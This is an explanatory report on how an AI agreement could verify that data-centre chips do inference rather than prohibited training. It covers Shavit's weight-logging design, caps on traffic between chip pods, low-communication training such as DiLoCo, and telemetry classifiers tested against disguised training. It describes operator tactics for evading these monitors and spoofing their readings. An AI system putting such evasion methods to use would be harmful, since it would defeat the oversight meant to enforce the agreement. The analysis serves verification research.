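# Telling AI inference from training in a data centre: how an agreement could be verified

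## What would a verifier have to find out inside a data centre?

An AI data centre is a building full of accelerators, which are chips made for AI computing, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by fast links. Its owner can use those chips for training or inference. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to improve its performance. Inference runs a finished model to answer questions or write code, without changing the weights. The building looks the same from the street in both cases, so an agreement that limits training and permits inference needs some way to check which of them the chips inside are doing.

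Much of this research starts from a deal between two rivals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping to a bilateral agreement. Suppose the two have agreed to stop training runs above a certain size, while companies on both sides go on serving users. Each has reason to suspect the other, because the benefits of a stronger model go mostly to whoever trains it, while the risks spread across humanity. A government that thinks the risks are fairly low may therefore race ahead even if it would prefer that nobody did. Switching the chips off would rule out prohibited training, but it would also shut down systems that may by then create a great deal of wealth or support critical services. The verifier, the party that checks compliance, therefore has to work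 out what the chips are running while they stay on, and the operator, the party that runs the data centre, may be trying to mislead it.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, depending on how long they run and in what configuration. The comparison makes AI verification look a little easier than it is, because inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas a trained model is a file that Shavit concedes its owner could copy undetectably.

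### What the chips do

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with a forward pass, in which the chips multiply numbers that stand for the tokens by the model's weights, layer after layer, to predict the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and measures the error. The backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the error.

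The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, explains why. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies a matrix A, which holds N tokens as rows of P numbers, by a matrix B of P × M weights. This takes 2NPM floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit for amounts of AI computing), one multiplication and one addition for each pairing of a token with a weight. The backward pass needs two products of the same size, one to calculate the gradient for the weights in B and one to pass the error back to A so that the layer before can do the same. Training therefore takes six operations per weight per token, while inference takes two. With 100 billion weights, that makes 600 billion operations per token in training and 200 billion in inference.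 The research organisation Epoch AI also gives two to one as the usual ratio of backward to forward arithmetic, but finds that it is one to one in a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass the error to, and as high as three to one in some networks trained on small batches of data.

Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the same model and works on different data, so the groups compute different gradients. They have to combine these gradients before continuing, or the copies would drift apart. In Abhinav Bhatele's lecture slides from the University of Maryland, the copies do this after every batch. Engineers also split a single model among chips in several ways. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, calculates the point at which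 communication becomes the bottleneck for four such schemes.

In the last step, the optimiser update, the chips change the weights, and then the cycle starts again. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single GPU and found that this short step makes training stand out most. They expect memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch numbers from its memory, to limit the speed of this step, leaving the arithmetic units comparatively idle.

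Inference has no backward pass and no weight update, but it has two phases that load the chip differently. In the first, called prefill, the chips read the whole prompt in one parallel step, which an article in the magazine ACM Queue describes as compute-intensive. In the second, called decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. During decode, the chip fetches a great many numbers from memory and does little with each. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research centre imec, gives this as a central reason why serving is slow. Serving many users together lets the chip reuse the weights it has fetched, but it must still fetch a separate cache of intermediate results for each user's conversation.

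From these steps follow some physical differences that a verifier might observe.

Network traffic is probably the most obvious sign of training. A gradient holds one number per weight, so at two bytes a number, the gradient for a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, and the copies of the model being trained must combine their gradients over and over. The answer to a user is only a few bytes per token. Large models also need several chips for inference, and those chips exchange data constantly, so heavy traffic between groups of chips is more suspicious than heavy traffic within a small group, which proves little.

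*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes training as alternating about once a second between a high-power phase of computing and a low-power phase of gradient sharing. During inference, requests join and leave the batch at every step, so the power fluctuates without a regular cycle.

Training and inference also differ in memory use, because training's backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 64-layer model training on four million tokens at a time, which would need about 84 terabytes to store all of these results. Inference stores a cache of the conversation, which takes 8 gibibytes for one user with about 8,000 tokens of text in a model of similar shape. In practice, developers narrow the gap by saving only some of the intermediate results during training and recomputing the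 rest.

The threefold difference in arithmetic between training and inference is of limited use because it is a difference per token, and a verifier outside the machine cannot count tokens. A chip that reads three times as many tokens in prompts does the same amount of arithmetic as one that trains. However, it is hard to train without the backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the energy this pass uses as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, whatever software they write.

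All these signs describe how engineers train models when nobody is checking for it. Some permitted work also makes the signs less clear, and reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and then learns from their scores, combines inference and training in a single job.

### Four questions that sound like one

"Is this data centre training?" can stand for at least four questions, and a method that answers one may be useless for another.

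The simplest question is whether any training is happening. Rahman and Tajdari use their detector to answer this for each chip. A yes-or-no answer may reveal too little about a whole facility, because a company that serves users will often be adjusting small models as well. Kimpson and colleagues simulate a data centre where four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs run in the background whether or not the operator is cheating. Their detector has to detect one dominant run on top of those.

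If the agreement sets a cap, the verifier needs to know how much computing went into training. Existing rules already use such thresholds. One approach is compute accounting: the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and the question becomes whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation. Figures from Shavit show how little slack there is. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a projection for a model with a trillion weights, would take 1.47 million chip-days on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, or about 4,000 chips for a year. An operator with 100,000 such chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. The forbidden run fits into 4% of that, so the verifier would have to account for more than 96% of the chip time to rule it out. (Shavit assumes that every chip works at full speed. Real runs are less efficient and would take up a larger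 share.)

A verifier could also ask whether the chips are running only the work the operator has declared. To answer this, the verifier would compare the declaration with some trace of what happened, and would not need a general theory of what training looks like. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data passing in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for all of it. The paper does not address whether the declared work is allowed. Researchers have also begun to test the comparison on real chips. The measurements for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include episodes of training hidden inside declared serving.

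A verifier would also have to find out which model is running, which a test for training would not reveal. A data centre that only does inference could still be serving a model that somebody trained in secret elsewhere, or a different version from the one that passed its safety tests.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat checks of this kind as part of a larger scheme. A verifier must confirm that declarations are accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that no large clusters of chips are hidden. A cheater will target the weakest check, so the whole regime is about as strong as that one. The weakest may well be the search for hidden chips, which inspections inside declared data centres do not help with. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed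 agreements and expect that, as violations need less computing, monitoring of known facilities will hold up but finding hidden ones will become intractable.

### Who might cheat

How good a check has to be depends heavily on who is trying to get past it.

A cloud customer rents chips and controls only the software that runs on them. The cloud provider controls the operating system, the hardware and the sensor readings, and can itself act as the verifier. The customer can disguise the job, or split it among several providers so that each sees only a harmless-looking piece, but the customer cannot falsify the sensor readings.

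A company that owns its hardware can fake its chips' readings, because it controls the full software stack and decides what runs when. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that telemetry, a chip's reports of its own power, temperature and so on, passes through software in the operator's hands, which could invent the numbers or replay a recording from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and state that their results hold against a hardware owner only if some protected mechanism in the chip prevents such faking. The owner can also open up the machines. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally think unlimited physical access is enough to defeat a chip's built-in protections, though doing so usually leaves damage that an inspector could find.

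A state can do all this, and it can also press several companies into contributing chips to one secret run or interfere with chips before they reach the data centre. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion alone, and they caution against judging what a government could do by what companies do to save money. Slowing training by 20% to make it resemble inference would be a poor business decision, but such an opponent could afford it. They want verification to raise the cost of cheating by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. This is a very high bar, but they add that weaker measures can still help, especially in combination.

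Shavit assumes an opponent that will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. Even an imperfect check can therefore help deter it, if the chance of exposure is high enough.

### Errors and secrets

A check can be judged by its detection rate, the share of forbidden runs it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of permitted work it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for an alarm tends to raise both, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, and a cloud provider to accept more missed runs in order to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

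A check that looks at five minutes of data at a time makes 288 decisions a day, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would wrongly flag an honest data centre about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also use a false-alarm rate for a whole run, which they set at 0.1%. How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving up through focused investigations to temporary pauses. Detection rates also need careful reading, because researchers measure them on the disguises they thought of, and a real operator would pick the one that works best.

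The most direct check would be to let inspectors read everything on the chips, and no operator would agree to it. The weights are the product of the whole investment, and whoever copies them has the model. The code reveals how to build the next one. The prompts and answers belong to customers. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures this information could be as sensitive for a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. (That is perhaps less hopeless than it sounds, since Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were.)

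One way to protect the operator's secrets is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks. It runs the agreed tests on the secrets and outputs little more than a pass or a fail. Nobody has an easy way to build one that two hostile states would both trust. The other way is to measure something crude from outside, such as power, and never touch the data. This can still leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used such physical traces to recover a model's structure and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. A finer sensor may catch more cheating but may also reveal more confidential information.

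### Shavit's design

Much of the later work builds on Shavit's 2023 paper, which set out a three-part design that a verifier might use to police large training runs without seeing the operator's data.

At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would briefly pause the work and copy the portion of the model's weights then in memory. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in false weights just before each copy. The operator keeps the copy, and the firmware logs a hash of it, a short cryptographic fingerprint that no other set of weights will match in practice. The operator must also keep a transcript of every training run, including its settings, its data in order and the weights saved along the way. To check that a transcript leads to the logged weights, the verifier picks some segments and has them rerun on a trusted cluster.

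Inspection is the second part, since an operator might tamper with the logging. Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. If a share q of the operator's chips carries evidence of the forbidden run, then n random inspections all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and a detection rate of p requires

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

The trillion-weight run uses about 4,000 of the operator's 100,000 chips. In Shavit's scheme, each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. An inspected chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance (q) of holding a snapshot from the run, and sixty inspections a year would catch the run with 90% probability. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the same operator would face about 24,300 inspections a year, so the scheme suits only very large runs. The guarantee also covers only runs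 of at least twice the permitted size, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation. For a worldwide stock of ten million faster chips and runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimates a need for about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

None of this works if the operator owns chips that nobody knows about, so the third part is a directory that records who owns each chip from the factory onwards. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023, so such a directory is at least conceivable.

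Shavit presented this as a high-level design with open problems and said it was not ready to build. Known methods for checking transcripts relied on rules of thumb, and other researchers had already fooled some of them. Hundreds of thousands of accelerators were in use, many without the security features that the logging needs. There was also no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling. Shavit wrote that until someone found one, a fraction of the chips would have to stay exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored.

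## Does the traffic between chips give training away?

A verifier that cannot see what a chip is computing can still measure or limit what the chip sends to other chips. That might be enough to police large training runs, because they need thousands of chips that keep exchanging results.

Copies of a model in training have to combine their gradients, usually at every step, so that the operator ends up with one model that has learned from all the data. Copies serving users don't need to exchange anything like this, because each handles separate requests. One might be answering a question about tax while another translates a letter.

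The chips that hold a single copy of a model must exchange data even during inference, so a cap would have to apply to traffic in and out of the whole group, or pod. Links inside the pod stay fast, so it can serve users at full speed, while links between pods become too slow for training across many of them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 described a "fixed set", a small group of chips that are tightly linked to each other but hard to network with other chips. Scher and Thiergart developed the idea later that year. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and an outside connection wide enough for the tokens of users' prompts and answers but too narrow for gradients. They considered this an especially promising way to classify what chips are doing because it would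 need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see the operator's code.

A limiter only has to count bytes, so the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. That makes a limiter less intrusive than the taps proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which record a fingerprint of the data itself.

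### The size of the gap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin work through the case of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. In a 16-bit format, at two bytes per weight, its gradient takes up

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 terabytes (TB).

Each node, a machine or group of chips that holds a copy, has to send this much data and receive the same amount at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, which the paper gives as a reasonable order of magnitude, the traffic averages about 270 gigabytes per second.

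For inference, they assume 10,000 tokens per second per chip, roughly the most that current hardware achieves with this model. A pod of 72 chips would then handle 720,000 tokens per second, or about 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s) at two bytes per token. Training needs well over 100,000 times as much. They call these estimates imprecise, but a tenfold error in either one would not close the gap.

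If a limiter capped the traffic at 1 MB/s, a single exchange of gradients would take 1.34 million seconds, or about 15 days, compared with ten seconds for an entire training step without the cap. Large runs need thousands of steps, and even one thousand would take more than forty years.

The right level for the cap is less obvious. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests 100 kilobytes per second (kB/s) per rack, based on actual use. Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month on hardware equivalent to some three million H100 accelerators, or around 20 kB/s for a rack of 100. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose 1 MB/s to suit their own small test cluster, and they estimate that a fully loaded 72-chip pod would exceed that limit with text alone.

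*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the start-up Lucid Computing, proposes a much looser cap of 125 MB/s, averaged over a minute. This is roughly double the 60 MB/s that a pod might take in at most when running at full capacity on prompts full of images, according to the brief's calculations, which an AI research tool produced. The three proposals differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Any of them would work against ordinary training, since even at 125 MB/s the exchange for the 671-billion-weight model takes three hours. The choice matters much more if the operator trains in a way that needs less communication.

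### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose project Scher supervised, published results from a working prototype in July 2026. They used two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, connected by an ordinary Ethernet link. A small monitoring program on each machine counted the bytes going in and out, and a database sampled the counts every 15 seconds. The researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

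In their basic comparison, training across the two machines produced about 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) of traffic between them, and inference about 10 kB/s, again a factor of 100,000. To see whether the design of the model mattered, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all its eight billion weights for every token, and a smaller version of Mixtral, which uses only some of its weights. Both runs sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the machines.

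One worry about a cap was that serving images and videos might look like training, because they are much larger than text. To test this, the researchers ran an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, at one request every two seconds. Its traffic peaked at around 700 kB/s, while text summaries requested at the same rate stayed far below that. Video produced less traffic than images because each five-second clip took so long to compute that the machines had little to send. All of this traffic fits under a cap of 1 MB/s, but image generation comes close, and a faster pod would probably exceed the cap. The researchers recommend tailoring the limit to the work a cluster does.

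The test was very small. The models fitted on one or two GPUs, and the main text-serving test ran on a single machine, so little data needed to pass between it and the other machine. Companies often spread inference over dozens of chips in many machines, which would not work with a limiter around each machine. The test also left out AI companies' experiments, which take up a significant share of their computing, and non-AI work such as weather simulation.

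The prototype also did not account for caching. The cache of intermediate results for one conversation of about 8,000 tokens took 8 gibibytes in the example from How To Scale Your Model. Moving it to another pod at 1 MB/s would take more than two hours, so operators who now move such caches between groups of chips would have to stop. Serving under a cap is possible but may be less efficient, and the prototype does not show by how much.

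### Training with less communication

The main threat to this approach is a family of methods that developers invented to train one model on computers that are far apart. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, perhaps 500. The groups then average the changes they have made to the weights since their common starting point, and continue from the result. Each exchange is as large as in ordinary training, but there is only one about every 500 steps. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and if the interval is too long the model gets worse.

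Sarbakysh and Moskvin simulated a cheating operator. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, with the machines exchanging data only every 500 steps. Total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady 2 GB/s, there were occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s with no traffic between them. The spikes were still at least 150 times the alarm threshold of 1 MB/s, and the monitor flagged the run.

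This result is less reassuring for a hard cap on the link's speed than for an alarm. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run needed about an hour and a half to send its 10 TB. Sending the DiLoCo run's 100 GB through a 1 MB/s link would take about 28 hours. That is some twenty times slower than ordinary training, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give as an example of what a reasonable limit would impose. An operator who accepted the delay would also produce no spikes. A second alarm in the prototype, for more than 2 GB in an hour, would catch a link running at the full 1 MB/s, but the operator could avoid that alarm too by stretching the transfer to 50 hours.

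A larger model has more to exchange, so a cap slows its training more. But later methods also shrink each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends each number in 4 bits instead of 16. INTELLECT-1, a public training run for a model with about 10 billion weights, reportedly cut the traffic between copies 400-fold by exchanging rarely and sending 8-bit numbers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that developers could compress DiLoCo's exchanges by a factor of about 100.

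The table applies these figures to the 671-billion-weight model. It shows how many times longer training would take under each of the three proposed caps, assuming ten seconds of computing per step and no computing during an exchange.

| Training method | 100 kB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, exchange at every step | 1.3 million | 130,000 | 1,100 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | 2,700 | 270 | 3 |
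| The same, in 4-bit numbers | 670 | 68 | 1.5 |
| The same, with 100-fold compression | 28 | 4 | about 1 |

The newer methods therefore narrow the gap a lot. Every cap in the table is prohibitive for ordinary training, but only the strictest still imposes a hundredfold slowdown on DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers, and none does with 100-fold compression. These are calculations on paper, and they assume that the model learns as well as it would in ordinary training. INTELLECT-1 had far fewer than 671 billion weights, so it is weak evidence that the most aggressive combination would work at that size. It would still be unwise for a treaty to depend on that combination failing. According to the essay, there seems to be no fundamental reason why training must involve more communication than inference, and the limits are likely to weaken if developers, or AI systems, have long enough to work on better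 algorithms.

### Limits on memory and routing

The last column of the table suggests that the cap alone would not be enough, but Lucid Computing's design also limits the size of each pod. The example pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators with 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. Training takes far more memory per weight than inference, because the chips must also store gradients and the optimiser's running records. A model ten times larger, with 60 trillion weights, would need 480 to 960 TB for training, or the memory of 36 to 71 pods.

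This is a serious problem for DiLoCo, which assumes that each participant can hold the whole model. Here each participant would be a few dozen pods, so the heavy traffic that normally stays inside a participant would have to cross the capped links at every step.

Other training methods don't need a full copy of the model in one place. SWARM, for example, splits a model into successive stages, and each machine holds one stage and passes its results to a machine that holds the next. To block this, Lucid Computing would forbid pods from contacting each other directly and have a router send every incoming request to a randomly chosen pod. An intermediate result would then usually reach a pod that could not use it.

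The company estimates that, with all three restrictions in place, training the 60-trillion-weight model would take at least 350 times as long, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. Even at a slowdown of about 370 times, a run that normally takes 69 million chip-hours would take about 26 billion. That would occupy 720,000 accelerators for about four years and cost $50–100 billion in lost use of the chips.

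Nobody had built or attacked the design when Lucid Computing published it, and the numbers come from the same AI-generated appendix as the cap. They also depend on details an operator might influence. If the operator could decide which pods sit behind which router, the slowdown could drop to about 25 times. The company proposes that auditors control that assignment and reshuffle it at random, because the operator would then have to move tens of terabytes through the capped links after every reshuffle.

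This would also create extra work for honest operators. A user's second question would usually reach a different pod from the first, and that pod would have to reprocess the whole conversation. Web searches and code that a model runs would have to run outside the pod, with the results returned as new requests. Lucid Computing thinks developers could manage this with modest re-engineering, though it calls the requirement the most burdensome part of the design. Research would be disrupted more than ordinary serving, because engineers could no longer debug programs or install software inside a pod in the usual way.

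### Weaknesses and proposed fixes

The most obvious weakness of the July prototype is that the operator can falsify its readings. The monitor is a program on the operator's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. It also measures only the main network card and the link between GPUs inside a machine, so it would miss traffic on a management network or any other extra connection. An operator could also send bursts of traffic between the 15-second samples, until the hourly total set off the second alarm.

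They reply that a company could start using such a monitor voluntarily, within one country, after a couple of person-weeks of engineering, and that stronger versions could follow, such as one that uses security chips to authenticate the readings. A device that enforces a hard limit would not have the sampling problem, because it would hold back excess traffic whether or not anyone was monitoring it.

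The engineering company Amodo has built a prototype closer to this. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who regard it as a success, it limits bandwidth at each tray, a removable rack unit that holds a few accelerators. It does so with data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Putting the limit on a separate card separates it from the software that runs the AI work, which is an advance on a monitor that the operator can edit. However, the card is still in the operator's building, and a state could try to tamper with it or run another cable around it.

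Lucid Computing suggests that each side could build its own limiter, and inspectors could install the two in series so that all traffic passes through both. Neither side would then have to trust the other's device to enforce the cap. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared connections, including wireless ones, and the company proposes using cameras, sealed enclosures and random spot checks to find them.

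Loading a model is also difficult under the traffic limit. A pod needs the weights before it can serve anyone, and for a model with 671 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, they are as large as a full gradient. Loading them at 1 MB/s would take the same 15 days. In the prototype, loading even a small model exceeded the limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin think this can be fixed, for example by measuring total traffic over a longer period or permitting rare bursts. But DiLoCo produces rare bursts, so exempting them could allow the training that the cap is supposed to stop. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that loading weights sends data in only one direction, whereas training copies must both send and receive. A limiter could therefore allow large transfers into a pod while tightly capping what comes out. In their most careful option, the operator first places the weights on a server that the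 verifier trusts, which checks that the model is permitted before passing it on. This is safer but loses some of the simplicity that made the cap attractive, because the verifier needs a secure machine to handle the weights, the operator's most valuable secret.

A cap also doesn't limit training that stays inside one pod, and a modern pod is powerful. In Lucid Computing's calculations, a 72-chip rack performs 2.88 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second in training. Over a year that is about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 10²⁵ FLOP runs for which Shavit estimated the number of inspectors. At 8 to 16 bytes per weight, the rack's fast memory would hold the training state of a model with roughly a trillion weights.

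Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that their limits would not prevent such runs. They also leave open whether the limits would stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer resources and changes only a small set of added weights. Lucid Computing leaves fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod to a later phase, in which verifiers would rerun samples of the recorded work. Smaller pods would reduce the maximum amount of hidden training, but a pod has to be big enough to serve the largest permitted model, so that maximum will rise as those models grow.

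## Can the chips' own sensors tell training from inference?

A cap on traffic does not prevent training within a single pod, so a verifier would also need a way to tell what the pod's chips are doing. Any program on a machine with an Nvidia GPU can already read the chip's power draw, temperature and other measurements through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Operators use these readings to find overheating or failing chips. The readings show the physical effects of the work and contain no weights, text or code.

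In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a test of whether these readings are enough to recognise training. They used nine: the share of time the processor is busy, the same figure for the memory, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the GPU over its connection to the rest of the machine. A program collected all nine once a second without measurably slowing the chip.

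### Learning from labelled examples

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs, labelled each one and let a program find the differences, rather than writing a rule for what training looks like. Of these jobs, 867 were training, on models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and nearly half of the training jobs were disguised. Another 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The jobs ran on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 accelerators in machines of eight. The whole collection took only about 117 GPU-hours, so most runs were short.

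The researchers cut the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 numbers for each. These included the average power, how much it varied, whether it rose and fell at regular intervals, and how quickly memory use grew. They used these numbers to build a random forest, a type of classifier.

A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a window, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, and each branch ends in a classification. The program builds a tree step by step, choosing the questions that best separate the labelled examples. A single tree tends to fit quirks of the examples it was built from, so the program builds 400 trees, each from a random selection of the data, and combines their classifications into a probability that the chip is training. The verifier decides how high that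 probability must be to raise an alarm.

Changes over time matter because a snapshot of how hard the chip is working can mislead. On an H100, the researchers tried 286 configurations of work other than training and measured how many calculations the chip did per byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. For some language models, it matched training almost exactly while the chip was reading a prompt. The version of the classifier they propose for actual use therefore first decides whether the work is AI at all, then ignores the absolute levels of power and memory when deciding whether it is training.

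On runs left out of its training data, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It correctly identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

At that false-alarm rate, with 30-second windows, a chip running only permitted jobs would set off about 88 alarms a day, and 100,000 such chips would set off nearly nine million. A verifier would have to raise the alarm threshold or combine many windows before acting. Combining windows reduces random errors, but it doesn't help with a permitted job that resembles training every time it runs.

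### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against an operator trying to evade it, playing both evader and monitor for five rounds. In each round, they devised new disguises as the evader, then rebuilt the classifier with examples of those disguises as the monitor. This produced 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been rebuilt with examples of a family, it detected that family every time.

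It is harder to know how the classifier would do against a disguise nobody has thought of yet. To estimate this, the researchers left out each family of disguises in turn, built the classifier from other examples and tested it on the missing family. The table compares the results with those of the original classifier, which was built only from undisguised work. The ranges run from the hardest disguise in each round to the easiest.

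| Round | Type of disguise | Detected by the original classifier | Detected when that family was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining methods, adding idle time | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading disguised training over chips | 72–100% | 100% |
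| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

Eighteen of the families came from an evader who could not see how the classifier worked. On these, the average detection rate for a left-out family was 95.2%. With the two families from the last round included, it was 92.2%.

These averages weight every family equally, but a real operator would choose the most effective one. Detection stayed below 90% for five families. The hardest to catch was LoRA mixed with a lot of inference, which the classifier detected only 42.6% of the time. LoRA changes so few weights that it leaves little trace in the readings. This weakness matters less for an agreement that limits only the largest training runs than for one that also restricts fine-tuning. However, the next hardest family, detected 59.1% of the time, was training that kept the chip's utilisation low, which does not depend on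 LoRA.

Many of the disguises would slow training. The evader diluted training with up to 20 times as much inference, or left the chip idle for up to 95% of the time. With that much idling, a run would need 20 times as many chips or take 20 times as long. Rahman and Tajdari consider such overheads unviable for the largest models, but they are well below the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. A company with users to serve could also offset some of the loss from dilution by selling the inference.

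In the last round, the evader had full knowledge of the previous classifier, and some tactics then escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. But an evader may not need to steal it. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states could agree on monitoring devices with open-source designs that both sides have vetted, and a state might well ask for the same access to software that could be used to accuse it of cheating.

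Some disguises also left traces outside the GPU. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during several of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. The GPU's own readings don't include this extra power, so even a cheap second meter would have made those disguises harder to hide.

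### Unfamiliar chips and unfamiliar work

New accelerators come out often, so a verifier would want a classifier that also works on chips it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained one on eight GPU models and tested it on undisguised work on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. It made no errors on eight of them and was more than 99% accurate on the other, the B200. When they trained it on only one GPU model, accuracy stayed above 90% from one data-centre chip to another, but often fell below 50% from a consumer GPU to a data-centre chip. A verifier with examples from a good variety of chips could avoid this problem, at least for Nvidia's products. The researchers tested no chips from Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

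Training spread over several chips was the easiest to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even with types of disguise it had not seen before, probably because the evader also had to disguise the traffic between the chips. This is encouraging, since large training runs need thousands of chips. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in a single machine, so the researchers can only predict that training across many machines will be just as distinctive.

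A more serious gap is that the tests did not include a model serving many users at once, which is the main use the agreement would allow. The false-alarm rate in a commercial data centre could therefore be quite different from 3%. The researchers' list of training types also omits reinforcement learning, which combines training and inference. They wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit, and an operator who wrote custom low-level code might produce better disguises.

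One reading a second is also too slow to follow the power cycle of training, which repeats roughly once a second, because that would take at least two readings per cycle. Rahman and Tajdari leave faster sampling to future work.

### More detailed counters

Besides these nine readings, GPUs can report counters that record the details of individual operations, such as how many bytes a calculation loads from memory. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check the size of a model during inference. The amount of arithmetic and data in each step depends on the model's dimensions, so a program can search for dimensions that fit the counts. A provider's claim to be running a model of at least a certain size fails if a smaller model would also fit. In the test code on GitHub (sept-usc's *Wave*), the claimed sizes are a quarter above or below the true size.

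This helps identify which model is running, which the nine basic readings do not settle. But according to Rahman and Tajdari, the profiling tool that Wave uses makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. The tool is for debugging, and no operator would leave it on permanently. Occasional checks might be practical, as the test code examines only two generated tokens at a time. But an operator who could see a check coming might run the declared model only during the check.

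### Readings that the operator can forge

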